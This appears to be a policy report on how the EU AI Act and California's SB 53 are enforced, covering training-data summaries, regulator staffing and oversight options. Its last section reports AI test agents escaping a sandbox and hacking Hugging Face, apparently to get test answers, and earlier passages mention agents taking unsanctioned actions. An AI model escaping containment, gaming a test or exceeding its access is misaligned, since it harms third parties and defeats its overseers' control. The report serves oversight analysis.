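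Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (December 2025) reported that no meaningful training data summaries existed for GPT-5, Gemini 3 or Mistral's newest models. OpenAI and Google had published only very brief descriptions of their data. All three companies had signed the code.

Little had changed by March 2026, when ADAPT Centre's *New Findings from a Mozilla-funded project at the AI Accountability Lab* counted four developers with published summaries, all for small or open-source models. *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) reviewed five summaries and passed all but Microsoft's, which covered its small Phi model. OpenAI, Google and xAI had published no summaries. Later that month, an AI Office official said that some smaller developers had been forthcoming but larger ones had been hesitant to share information,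 including the summaries, as Bertuzzi (2026) reported for the news service MLex.

The largest developers then began to publish summaries. By about July, Maynard, who compiles the summaries in a dataset, had found eleven from seven developers, including Google. The Commission gained the power to impose fines on 2 August. By 7 August, the AI Accountability Lab, a research group at Trinity College Dublin, had found 39 summaries, including some from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI (*Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*, 2026).

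Part of that jump may come from better searching. The lab found several of the summaries almost by accident, on pages with no link to the model's other documents. Maynard also counted only summaries that used the official template. Neither problem explains why the best-known developers had no summaries in March but had some by early August.

Blankvoort and colleagues argued that if small teams could write a summary, rich companies could too. Large developers can handle the paperwork, but they may have more to lose from disclosure. Copyright holders are suing several of them, and a list of the websites a company copied could help the plaintiffs and would interest competitors. In the compliance condition, the gain from staying silent, g, was probably much larger for OpenAI than for a group of open-source researchers. That difference would explain the pattern even if both cared equally about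 the law.

The summaries that large developers did publish gave little detail. The lab graded most of them C for transparency and between C and D for usefulness. The template asks which internet domains a developer has crawled, but none named specific websites. Microsoft wrote that it "may use" a certain method to filter illegal content, which leaves readers unsure whether it did. The lab accused most developers of treating the summaries as a formality. However, its grades measure how much the summaries would help a rights holder, not whether a developer broke the law.

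Some of the 20 missing summaries on the lab's list may not be breaches either. OpenAI had published a summary for GPT-5.6 Luna but not for the related model GPT-5.6 Sol. The European Commission's *General FAQ* allows one summary to cover several models if its content would be the same for each. Outsiders can't check whether Luna and Sol meet that condition, because only OpenAI knows how their training data compared.

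### The AI Office's first information requests

In late August 2026 the AI Office used its new powers for the first time, sending out two sets of questions. One set, on safety and security, went to some developers of the most advanced models. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026), which relays an interview that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, gave to the news site Euractiv, reports that the AI Office asked how developers stop people or other AI systems from stealing a model, protect their physical infrastructure and monitor a model after its release. It also asked what access they give outside evaluators and whether they act on the evaluators' safety recommendations. These questions concern conduct that only insiders can see, unlike the duty to publish a summary.

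According to Mondaq, the other set went to more than 30 companies that had neither published detailed training-data summaries nor joined the informal talks. These companies were asked for the summaries and for an account of how they comply with EU copyright rules. Other reports give 30 as the combined figure for both sets.

Virkkunen said that some developers of advanced models received no security questions because the Commission had already been in close dialogue with them. Companies could avoid a formal demand by cooperating informally. This resembles Harrington's two inspection groups, and it gives developers a reason to join the talks whatever the size of a fine. It also means that a list of the companies questioned, if one is ever published, would be a poor guide to which developers are the least safe.

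Mätzler reports that the requests went out on 24 August, but Mondaq gives the date as 29 August. The earlier date is almost certainly right, because Borak (2026), also writing for MLex, quoted a Commission spokesman about the requests on 26 August. Mondaq's date was the Saturday of the weekend when Virkkunen wrote about the requests on LinkedIn. The Commission made a public statement on 1 September, according to The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026).

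Companies had to answer the AI Office's letters, even though Mätzler says the office titled them "Simple request for information". For some AI systems, a company may decline a simple request and risks a fine only if it answers and misleads the office. Mondaq explains that requests to developers of general-purpose models have a different legal basis. Under the text in the European Commission's *Article 91*, the Commission may ask these developers for the documents that the Act requires and for anything else it needs to assess compliance, and they must supply what it requests or face a fine. Virkkunen had told Agence Europe beforehand that such requests would "become mandatory" from August 2026 (reported by Pisonero Hernández).

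In October the Commission was still reviewing the replies, Arab 48 reported. The Commission had not named the recipients, and by early December it had announced no model evaluation, corrective order or fine.

The requests may already have had some effect on Chinese developers. In August the AI Accountability Lab could find a summary from only one Chinese company, MiniMax. By 2 December the lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* also listed summaries from ByteDance, Tencent and DeepSeek. The Commission has confirmed that it wrote to companies in Asia but has not confirmed that these three were among them, so the link is plausible but unproven.

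Compliance across all developers changed little between August and December. By December the lab had found 80 summaries and listed 46 as missing, so 63 percent of the models it thought needed a summary had one, compared with 66 percent in August. The list of models had more than doubled, so the number of summaries had grown roughly in line with new releases. Google accounted for 14 of the missing summaries and Anthropic for six, all for models older than the ones Anthropic had documented. Anthropic seems to have started publishing summaries at some point in 2026 and never added them for its earlier models, although the duty had applied to those models from the day they came out.

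The quality of the summaries didn't visibly improve either. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra a month after fines became possible, and its summary received the same grades for transparency and usefulness as the one for GPT-5.2, a C+ and a D+. Pleias, a small French developer, got an A+ for both.

Microsoft did more than the law required in one respect, by publishing summaries for Phi-1 and Phi-2, small models from 2023 that don't need them until August 2027, if the Act covers them at all. Writing them presumably took little work, and Microsoft may have wanted one procedure for the whole Phi family.

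### OpenAI's framework and GPT-5.3-Codex

California did not have a year of duties without penalties, as the EU did, because both took effect under SB 53 on 1 January 2026. California is instead a test of how developers behave when an authority can sue but has never done so.

The duty to publish a safety framework changed little for the best-known developers. Anthropic had published one in September 2023, OpenAI in December 2023, and Google DeepMind and Meta by February 2025, all before Governor Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic were also publishing safety reports, usually called system cards, with their major models. The bigger change was that developers now had a legal duty to follow their frameworks, and a dispute about that duty began within six weeks.

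On 5 February OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. It was OpenAI's first model rated "high" for cybersecurity risk under its Preparedness Framework, meaning it might help somebody cause significant harm through hacking. According to *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026), the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, alleged that this rating required OpenAI to add safeguards against misalignment before release. Such safeguards are supposed to stop a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do. OpenAI didn't appear to have added them.

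OpenAI replied that the Midas Project had misread the framework, but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". It pointed to the safety report released with the model, which says the extra safeguards are necessary only when high cybersecurity risk occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability. The model had not shown it in OpenAI's tests, and the company's internal experts, including its Safety Advisory Group, agreed. OpenAI said it was confident it had complied with SB 53.

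The Midas Project replied that OpenAI admits it has no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relies on substitute tests, and that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. The group also argued that OpenAI should have fixed any unclear wording before the release. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group that co-sponsored SB 53, wrote that the documents didn't look ambiguous to him.

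California's attorney general took no public action at the time. A representative told Nolan that the office was committed to enforcing state laws, including those on AI safety, but would not confirm or deny an investigation. No court has ruled on the allegation.

OpenAI argued that it didn't need the safeguards, and did not claim to have used them. The case therefore depends on what OpenAI had promised and whether the model was autonomous enough for the promise to apply. OpenAI wrote the promise, explained its meaning when the question arose, and ran the tests that determined whether it applied. To challenge the result, an attorney general would need OpenAI's internal test records and perhaps earlier drafts of the framework.

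It is also uncertain how courts would read an ambiguous safety framework. In contract disputes, courts often read an unclear term against the party that drafted it, but in penalty cases they tend to resolve doubts in the defendant's favor. A framework under SB 53 is a bit like both, since the developer drafts it alone and the state can punish a breach. If courts resolve doubts in the developer's favor, developers will gain from writing unclear frameworks.

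### When a developer can rewrite its own duty

Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, complained that SB 53 requires companies to "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it. A company may also change the plan. After a material change to its framework, a large developer has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification, and from then on it must follow the new version.

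A developer can substantially change its own safety policy, as Anthropic did when it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. The company had pledged to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that it dropped this pledge and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new policy relies more on published safety roadmaps and risk reports.

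The old pledge may never have been enforceable in California, because Anthropic had published a separate framework for SB 53 in December 2025. But nothing in the law would stop a developer from making the same change to its SB 53 framework. Suppose a framework promises a pause, and a dangerous test result arrives while a rival is about to release a similar model. The developer would break the law by continuing, but probably not if it first published a new framework without the promise and explained that competition had made the promise impractical. The attorney general would then have no broken promise to sue over, though the publicity could hurt the developer and employees might object.

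Strict enforcement could give developers more reason to replace precise promises with vaguer ones, and the most careful company has the most promises to weaken. But revising a promise doesn't always mean that a company will do less. Anthropic might never have kept its pledge to pause if its rivals had kept going, and regulators can learn more from a weak promise made honestly than from a strong one the company would abandon under pressure.

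European law is less exposed to this problem. Developers that sign the safety chapter of the code also write their own frameworks, but the AI Act itself requires them to assess and mitigate systemic risks. If a developer deleted an important safeguard from its framework, the AI Office could still argue that the remaining measures were inadequate. The office would then have to show what adequate measures are, which is harder than showing that a developer broke its own commitment.

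### Published documents and actual risks

A published framework reduces risk only if the developer follows it and the steps in it work. Most of the evidence from before enforcement is about what developers published. The main public evidence from the EU's first year on the duties that matter most for safety, such as testing models and mitigating systemic risk, is the Commission's statement that most of the relevant developers had signed the code and were implementing it. That statement rests on confidential talks, and the AI Office had a reason to present its cooperative approach as a success. In July 2026, near the end of that year, OpenAI and Anthropic, which had both signed the code, disclosed that their models had broken into outside organizations during tests. The incidents are a reason to doubt that signing the code made testing safe, though they don't prove that either company broke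 the AI Act.

Publication helps others detect a breach. The Midas Project could accuse OpenAI only because OpenAI had published both its framework and a safety report that rated the model's cybersecurity risk as high. Without those documents, outsiders would probably not have learned that OpenAI had left out the safeguards. In the compliance condition, publication raises q, the chance that somebody exposes a breach without help from an authority, which gives developers a reason to publish less.

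### Early compliance and the strong claim

The strong claim would be refuted if a large developer took a burdensome step because of the law, without a credible threat of enforcement. None of the early examples clearly qualifies. The safety frameworks of 2023 and 2024 came before the laws. Signing the code took little effort. Microsoft's early Phi summary was for a small model and received a failing grade. The open-source groups that complied promptly show that some developers obey without a credible threat, but they aren't large developers.

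Anthropic's decision to share Mythos is the best candidate for compliance before enforcement began, because giving officials access to a powerful hacking tool carries security risks. But the decision came after months of requests and about two months before the Commission could require access. Anthropic may also have wanted good relations with European governments, or thought those governments needed to prepare for models like Mythos.

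The training-data summaries are better evidence because there are two dates to compare. OpenAI, Google and xAI published no proper summary for at least seven months after the duty began in August 2025. The power to impose fines began in August 2026, and all three had published by the end of the first week, before the AI Office had sent any formal requests. This contradicts the version of the claim in which an authority must act first, but it fits the version in which credible enforcement is enough, since the powers had a known starting date and there was an office to use them.

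Other explanations are possible. The Commission released the template only shortly before the duty began, and a company with hundreds of data sources might need months to fill it in. Press coverage in March named the companies and embarrassed them. Some may have treated August 2026 as the real deadline because it was in their lawyers' calendars, without anyone estimating a fine. That last explanation is hard to separate from deterrence, since the penalties were the only reason the date was in the calendar.

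The result may not carry over to safety testing. Managers who see no moral reason to help copyright plaintiffs may still want to prevent a catastrophe, so they might test their models even with no regulator watching. On the other hand, outsiders noticed a missing summary within months, but they would probably never notice a skipped test. Setting a starting date also seems to have a limited effect. The threat of fines made large developers publish something, but four months later their summaries were still vague and many were still missing.

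## What regulators need in order to detect and prove a breach

To catch a developer that skips a safety test, an authority needs a source of information, staff to follow it up, technical expertise, legal powers to demand evidence, and money to go to court. Together these make up the authority's regulatory capacity, which largely determines p in the compliance condition, the chance of being caught and sanctioned.

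### One skipped test, from first sign to court

Suppose a large developer in California promises in its safety framework to spend two weeks before every release testing whether the new model can break into computer networks. A rival announces a launch date, and managers stop the tests after four days. The company then publishes a transparency report saying it followed its framework. The model causes no visible harm.

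The authority can't start the case unless it hears from somebody who saw the tests end early, such as an engineer or an outside evaluator. The published report looks normal, and the duty to report incidents doesn't apply because there has been no incident. The EU's AI Office has opened separate channels for complaints from the public, for whistleblowers and for companies that build on another developer's model, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*. Of these three groups, only whistleblowers are likely to know how long a test lasted.

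Suppose an engineer does report the missing ten days to the state. If the office has too few staff, the report may wait for months behind complaints about other AI products. Meanwhile, the engineer may change jobs and stop answering calls, and the company may delete old chat messages under its normal retention policy.

An investigator without technical expertise might ask for "all documents about safety testing" and receive thousands of pages in which the company calls the tests complete. An investigator who had run such tests would ask when each run started and stopped, which tasks the engineers dropped, and whether they tested the same version of the model that the company released. If asked why a test ended early, the company might reply that the results had stopped changing by the fourth day, so ten more days would have revealed nothing. That could be true, but an official without the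 expertise to judge it has to either accept the company's word or accuse it without knowing whether the explanation is sound.

Investigators also need legal powers, because a company can decline a voluntary request. In California the attorney general can issue subpoenas, although OpenAI's response to subpoenas is already in dispute. When the EU's AI Office demands documents, it must state the legal basis and purpose, set a deadline and warn of possible fines, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. The office can also interview company staff during investigations, according to AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026), and can evaluate the model if the documents are insufficient.

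In this case, interviews and logs would be more useful than an evaluation. Testing the model in September could show officials whether it can break into networks, but not whether the company ran its own tests in March. The power to evaluate models is more useful when a developer is accused of leaving a serious risk in place.

Money matters most once the company contests the case. If the state assigns four lawyers and two technical specialists for two years, at a full cost of $250,000 a year each, it spends $3 million to pursue a violation with a maximum fine of $1 million. An attorney general has to justify that cost to a legislature, even though the aim isn't to make a profit, and may prefer a cheap settlement.

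In court, the state has to show that the framework required two full weeks of tests for this model, that the company stopped early, and that no exception in the framework applied. The state can use the logs to prove that the company stopped early. The other two points depend on how a judge reads the framework and on which side's expert witnesses are more convincing.

An authority can do fairly well at every stage and still pose a weak threat. Suppose it has a 70 percent chance of succeeding at each of five stages: hearing about the breach, following it up in time, asking the right questions, obtaining the records and winning in court. Its chance of succeeding at all five is 0.7⁵, or about 17 percent. If a developer would gain $200 million by skipping tests, a $900 million fine deters it only if the chance of being fined is at least 22 percent, so at 17 percent it skips them. If the authority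 were certain to succeed at any one stage, its overall chance would rise to 24 percent and the developer would run the tests. If it always failed at one stage, its overall chance would be zero, however well it did at the other four.

These probabilities aren't independent, since a company that expects to lose in court may hand over its records sooner. Greater capacity to detect and prove breaches can't make up for a fine as small as California's.

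### Staff and budgets

The AI Office has published more about its staff than the American authorities have about theirs. In July 2026 a Commission official told Soares that the office had 145 staff in six teams (*Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, 2026). The regulation and compliance team had 34 people and the AI safety team had 38. Politis gives 71 for the two teams together. Press reports that only 36 or 37 people would police the most powerful models, such as *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026), counted the safety team alone.

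The number of technical staff is less clear. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reported that the Commission recruited 27 "technology specialists" for the office in two rounds of hiring, and attracted researchers from Google, the University of Oxford and the UK's AI Security Institute. But the safety team had no permanent head from mid-2024 until the end of 2025. Matthieu Delescluse, who was appointed in January 2026, has a doctorate in neuroscience and long experience of telecoms policy but no direct background in AI safety, according to tportal's *Bruxelles povlači kočnicu najmoćnijim tvrtkama*. A manager doesn't need to run the tests personally, but the vacancy came at a bad time because the team was preparing for enforcement.

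A scientific panel of 60 independent experts adds to this expertise. Its members serve two-year terms and cover subjects such as evaluation methods, technical auditing and systemic risk, according to The Brussels Times' *EU launches expert bodies to guide AI Act enforcement*. Under the AI Act, the panel can formally alert the office to a dangerous model, and the Commission can appoint panel members to help evaluate one. Because the members are advisers rather than employees, the office can't count on them to read company documents every week.

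Reports conflict about the AI Office's recruitment plans. AP reported in July that the office was expanding by 38 people who would begin to monitor companies. Soares described the same 38 posts as a proposal that depended on the EU's 2027 budget, and Politis expected about 40 posts to become available during 2027. Soares's account is more likely, because Politis also places the new posts in 2027. The European Parliament approved the 2027 budget in November, but it is unclear whether the posts have funding. The Brussels Times' *EU boosts 2027 budget to €211.5b, with key research, energy focus* lists the areas that received extra money and does not mention the AI Office.

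With 38 more people, the two teams would have about 110. The think tank Pour Demain recommended at least 160 supervisory staff for general-purpose models by 2030 and judged the office's projected budget inadequate (Lawfare, *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*). Nobody has measured how many officials it takes to supervise an AI developer, so 160 is a judgment about workload.

The current number may be enough for some tasks. If the office assigned five members of its safety team full-time to each of five large developers, it would still have 13 left. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, which campaigned for early enforcement, told Soares that the office should concentrate its limited resources on the few companies with the most capable models. Dagens PS's *EU blir världens AI-polis* reports that Laura Lazaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy & Technology disagreed about the priorities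 and warned that the office shouldn't let headlines about hacking and loss of control divert all its enforcement resources. The same officials also have to enforce transparency and copyright duties, and the office now oversees some AI products as well as models.

In November 2025, Jenner & Block's *California Continues To Lead On AI With New Legislation And Enforcement Steps* reported that California Attorney General Rob Bonta intended to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists". According to Mediafax, he told Reuters in 2026 that he was building an in-house program for AI oversight, accountability and regulation. Neither account gives a headcount or a budget. Bonta's office was also investigating Grok's sexualized images, following up complaints about chatbots and minors, and monitoring OpenAI after its restructuring, so the program's staff won't work only on SB 53.

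California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the state's incident reports, doesn't appear to have published how many staff read them. New York's DIGIT doesn't appear to have published its staff numbers either, although it has to be ready to supervise developers from January 2027. Companies, voters and legislators therefore can't tell even roughly how many AI specialists each office has.

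Two government bodies test advanced models but do not regulate developers. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency that sets technical standards. CAISI's predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, received up to $10 million from Congress in 2024. CAISI's current headcount is unclear. The UK's AI Security Institute reported funding of £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff in 2025.

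The table summarizes these figures. "None found" means that there appears to be no public figure for the authority's work on AI.

| Authority | Staff | Budget | Can it demand evidence? | Can it impose or seek penalties? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | 145, about 71 of them in the two enforcement teams | None found for enforcement alone | Yes, including access to models | Yes, through the Commission |
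| California Department of Justice | None found | None found | Yes, by subpoena | Yes, by suing |
| California Office of Emergency Services | None found | None found | Receives compulsory reports | No |
| New York DIGIT | None found | None found | Receives registrations and quarterly risk summaries | Attorney general seeks the large fines |
| US CAISI | None found | Up to $10 million for its predecessor in 2024 | No, it relies on voluntary agreements | No |
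| UK AI Security Institute | More than 100 technical staff (2025) | £66 million a year (2025) | No, companies choose what to submit | No |

### What developers can pay

According to Transformer, recent job advertisements for the AI Office listed salaries of $55,000 to $120,000, on which EU staff pay little tax. In December 2025 OpenAI advertised for a head of preparedness, who leads its work on severe risks, at $555,000 a year plus shares. That is a senior post and its pay is not typical, but the salary alone is more than four times the top of the AI Office's range.

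The difference in total resources is larger still. If all 71 people in the two enforcement teams earned $120,000, their combined pay would be about $8.5 million a year, or 1.7 percent of $500 million, the revenue threshold in the American state laws. A company with that much revenue could spend more on a single lawsuit than both teams' combined annual pay.

Some people accept lower pay for public work, as the AI Office's recruits from Google and elsewhere did. But Dagens PS reports that rigid EU pay scales still slow recruitment. An office can also lose an expensive year of training when a developer hires one of its specialists, who brings the developer detailed knowledge of how the office investigates.

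An authority can win a case without matching a developer's spending, because it can choose which breach to investigate. In the imagined case, a few log files would prove that the tests stopped early. Low pay is a bigger problem than being outspent if it means nobody at the authority knows those files exist.

### Expertise in one body and power in another

Technical expertise and enforcement power often belong to different public bodies. The UK's AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical staff but cannot order a company to do anything, while California's attorney general can sue a company but was still looking for an AI expert in late 2025. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo et al., 2026) examines the rules and institutions of places that have some influence over AI but host no developer of the most capable models. Its sample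 includes the EU, the UK, Japan, India and Brazil, and excludes the United States and China.

Five of the nine bodies classed as dedicated AI regulators have no enforcement powers. These are the UK's institute and similar institutes in Canada, Germany, India and Australia. Eleven of the jurisdictions studied have a body that evaluates AI, but only the EU's AI Office can act on its findings.

The five-in-nine figure partly reflects the classification. Governments set up most safety institutes to do research and testing, so it may be misleading to call them regulators and then find that they can't regulate. The finding about evaluation bodies is more informative because it doesn't depend on that label. Schwab and colleagues recorded each body's formal powers but not its staff, budget or technical ability, so a body could count as a regulator with full powers even if it had nobody able to use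 them.

In July 2026 the UK institute reported 19 occasions, across ten evaluation runs, on which AI agents took unsanctioned action against real systems or people. It can publish such findings and warn the developer, but it has no statutory mandate and can't compel a change to the model. Influence doesn't always depend on formal power, though. A Japanese expert told Schwab and colleagues that companies in Japan understand ministry guidance to mean "obey". An American developer probably wouldn't treat a British research institute the same way.

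Keeping testers and prosecutors apart can also help preserve voluntary access to models. Developers submit models to the UK institute voluntarily, and they might stop if its results could be used in a lawsuit. A government that gave the institute power to fine companies would therefore also have to give it power to demand access. The EU has given both powers to one office, so the office doesn't depend on developers' goodwill, but its staff now have to learn to run the tests as well.

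Information can also fail to pass between agencies. In California, emergency officials receive the incident reports and the attorney general brings the lawsuits. An official trained to respond to disasters has to recognize when a report suggests that a developer broke a commitment in its safety framework, and then tell the lawyers. In the EU, Anthropic offered the EU's cybersecurity agency access to its Mythos model, and that agency supports the Commission department that includes the AI Office, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. The arrangement provides expertise the office may lack, but the office has to rely on another agency's reading of the evidence.

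Many other governments never receive the evidence. Schwab and colleagues found that fewer than a quarter of the risk-assessment provisions they identified require anybody to share the result with a named authority. Of 136 provisions on evaluating AI, 90 allow or require self-assessment and only 30 mention an independent third party. Most of the 136 name a type of test without stating what result would count as a failure, which would make a breach hard to prove even for a regulator with perfect access.

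### Texas thrifts and Boeing's checks on itself

A sudden loss of staff at an American bank supervisor provides unusually good evidence on the effects of supervisory capacity. In 1983 the office that supervised thrifts (savings institutions that mainly made home loans) in Texas and four nearby states moved from Little Rock to Dallas. Most of its supervisory staff refused to move, and the office examined thrifts less often until it had rebuilt its team. The federal rules for thrifts in those states were the same as elsewhere.

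*The Effect of Bank Supervision and Examination on Risk Taking* (Kandrac and Schlusche, 2021) compared thrifts that lost oversight with thrifts in other districts. Those that lost oversight made riskier loans and grew faster. They earned more for a while, but costly failures became more common.

The supervisor's capacity changed while the law stayed the same, so the study is direct evidence that a statute's effect depends on who enforces it. The main doubt is whether the region's thrifts would have taken more risks anyway, since Texas had an oil and property boom and then a crash. The comparison with other thrifts reduces this doubt but doesn't remove it.

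The result supports only the weak version of the claim that enforcement changes conduct. Kandrac and Schlusche measured risk-taking, much of which was legal, and they didn't study an industry with no supervisor. Thrift owners also had a special incentive to gamble, because federal insurance protected their depositors from the losses. AI developers have no such insurance, but they too could keep the profits from a risky release while other people bore most of the harm from a catastrophe.

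Boeing's 737 MAX illustrates a different weakness. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which must approve an aircraft design before airlines can fly it, lets some of a manufacturer's employees carry out checks on the agency's behalf. A few dozen FAA staff oversaw about 1,500 such employees at Boeing. Two 737 MAX aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, flight-control software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a false reading from one sensor.

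In 2020, a House committee that investigated the Boeing 737 MAX crashes reported that Boeing had withheld important information about the plane's MCAS flight-control software from the FAA. In a simulator in 2012, a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond when the software activated wrongly, and considered the result catastrophic. The committee found no evidence that Boeing told the FAA, although some Boeing employees who were supposed to represent the agency knew about the test. In an internal Boeing survey from 2016, 39 percent of respondents in that role reported undue pressure.

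The Boeing case shows that a regulator with the power to ground an aircraft can fail to use it because the people who know about a problem work for the manufacturer. One disaster can't show how often delegation fails, and the FAA had approved many safe aircraft under similar arrangements. The case also doesn't prove that more FAA staff would have prevented the crashes, because extra engineers could also have missed information that Boeing kept from them.

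AI safety laws leave even more to the company. Boeing had to meet the FAA's standards and obtain its approval, but a developer under SB 53 writes its own framework, runs its own tests and can release a model without seeking approval.

### Ways to close the gap

#### Paying more and borrowing staff

After the thrift crisis, Congress allowed federal banking regulators to pay more than the normal civil-service scale. Governments could do the same for AI specialists, though nurses or tax inspectors might reasonably ask why their own scale stayed the same. Even a generous scale wouldn't match developers' pay, but it only has to make the job affordable for people who already want it. Paying 20 specialists an extra $150,000 each would cost $3 million a year, about the same as the imagined lawsuit.

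Secondment, in which the authority borrows an expert from another employer for a year or two, is quicker. Developers are the obvious source, but borrowing from them raises the risk of capture, where an authority comes to serve the firms it regulates. An engineer who expects to return to a developer has a reason not to embarrass it. Universities and safety institutes are safer sources. For example, the UK institute could lend specialists to a prosecutor, though developers might then become more reluctant to let it test their models.

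#### Charging the industry

New York's Department of Financial Services, which houses DIGIT, already charges banks and insurers for the cost of supervising them. If five large developers shared the $8.5 million payroll calculated above, each would pay $1.7 million a year. Fees would also protect an authority from a legislature that wanted to weaken it quietly by cutting its budget.

The main objection to funding the authority through fees is that it would depend on the companies it regulates. The US Office of Thrift Supervision relied on fees from the savings institutions it supervised, and a Senate investigation found that Washington Mutual alone supplied 12 to 15 percent of the office's revenue. The office supervised leniently, and Washington Mutual collapsed in 2008. Savings institutions could also switch regulators by changing their charter, which gave the office a reason to please them.

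If five developers funded an AI authority, each would supply about a fifth of its budget, but a developer couldn't easily escape a fee that applied to everybody who sold models in the state. The European Commission charges very large online platforms a supervision fee under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online content. It caps the fee at a share of each platform's profits, so loss-making platforms have paid nothing. A similar cap would exempt any AI developer that was losing money, however large.

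#### Outside evaluators and resident inspectors

Evaluators from private firms or research groups could supply expertise that an authority lacks. They already test some models before release, and in the imagined case an evaluator might notice that the developer had ended its tests early. But evaluators depend on the developer if it chooses and pays them, as the plants in Gujarat did with their auditors. Random assignment and payment from a central fund, the remedy tested in Gujarat, could work for AI if there were enough qualified evaluators. If only a few firms were competent, there would be few to assign from, and most of their staff might have worked for a developer or hope to.

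An authority could also put its own people inside the companies. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) notes that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stationed full-time inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. The paper covers how governments could verify a ban on certain AI research, which is much harder than checking compliance with safety duties. An inspector at the imagined developer would have seen that the tests stopped on the fourth day.

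Inspectors who share a building with engineers for years may start to see problems as the engineers do, so an authority would need to rotate them. Their discretion is also a concern. *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers* supports giving officials wide powers to gather information and exercise judgment, but acknowledges that officials with these powers sometimes have limited accountability. It argues that supervision should be used only where no other kind of regulation could achieve the goal.

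#### Rewarding whistleblowers

Employees are the easiest source of information about a skipped test, because they already have it. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the sanctions it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010, according to Scher. Its program covers only cases with sanctions above $1 million, so a single maximum fine under SB 53, which is $1 million, would not qualify. Without that limit, the reward would be $100,000 to $300,000, which may be less than a year's pay for an engineer who risks never working in the industry again. For a $900 million fine, the reward would be $90 million to $270 million.

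Large rewards can attract false or trivial tips, and a small office might spend most of its time rejecting these. Large rewards could also tempt an employee to stay silent until a breach grew more serious and the likely fine rose. Such a delay could be very harmful when the duty is meant to prevent catastrophes. Reducing the reward for late reports would help, if the authority could establish when the employee first knew of the breach.

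#### Compulsory reports and records

A law can require a developer to send its test results to an authority without waiting for a request, and to keep its logs for several years. Keeping the logs would preserve the evidence in the imagined case even if the tip waited in a queue. Scher suggests that at least five employees from different divisions could regularly sign statements that a company is obeying a research ban. For a safety duty, they could sign that the company had finished each promised test. A false statement would then expose particular employees, any of whom might refuse to sign.

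But the company would still write the reports and could pick cooperative signatories. The authority would also need staff who could read the reports critically, or the filings might help the developer. If officials had received the four-day test log and raised no objection for a year, the developer's lawyers could argue that the state had known about the shorter tests and accepted them.

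## The Hugging Face breach and the lawsuits that followed

In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. California's SB 53 had been in force for more than six months, but state officials said it didn't require OpenAI to report the breach. In November, the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI under much older laws. The case is the closest any has come to enforcing safety duties against one of the largest developers, though no court has ruled on the allegations.

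### From the breach to the subpoena

OpenAI was measuring how well two of its models could hack, so it had switched off the filters that normally stop them from attempting cyberattacks. It ran the agents in a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to keep them off the internet. They escaped and attacked Hugging Face, apparently to obtain the answers to the test. About 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days, according to the state's complaint, which Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) summarizes.

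KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion itself, days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own testing. Hugging Face disclosed the breach publicly on 16 July. On 21 July OpenAI said that two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one, were responsible. Hugging Face found that the agents had accessed five customer datasets.

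On 3 August, 15 Republican state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in a letter sent through the office of the Iowa Attorney General (2026). They told OpenAI to preserve eleven kinds of records and warned that a court could penalize it for losing them. Such a warning makes it harder for a company to delete old messages under its normal retention policy while an authority is still deciding what to do. The attorneys general also told OpenAI to protect whistleblowers and to stop tests that prompt its models to carry out advanced hacking until it could show that it had them under control. None of the 15 states has a law like SB 53, so they cited possible violations of consumer-protection and privacy laws.

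A week later, California legislators held a hearing on the breach. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told them the breach "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy and consumer protection committee, said it was unclear whether anybody was complying with the law.

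OpenAI published its own account on 26 August, and two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, published another late that month. OpenAI had let the researchers examine only 18 days of activity, from 26 June to 13 July, although it had detected irregular activity in May. The researchers also agreed not to investigate how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how the company had handled the incident. They could therefore describe what the agents did but not determine whether managers had ignored warnings. Nathan Calvin of Encode, quoted in Mission Local, said the report was good but did not address OpenAI's organizational failures.

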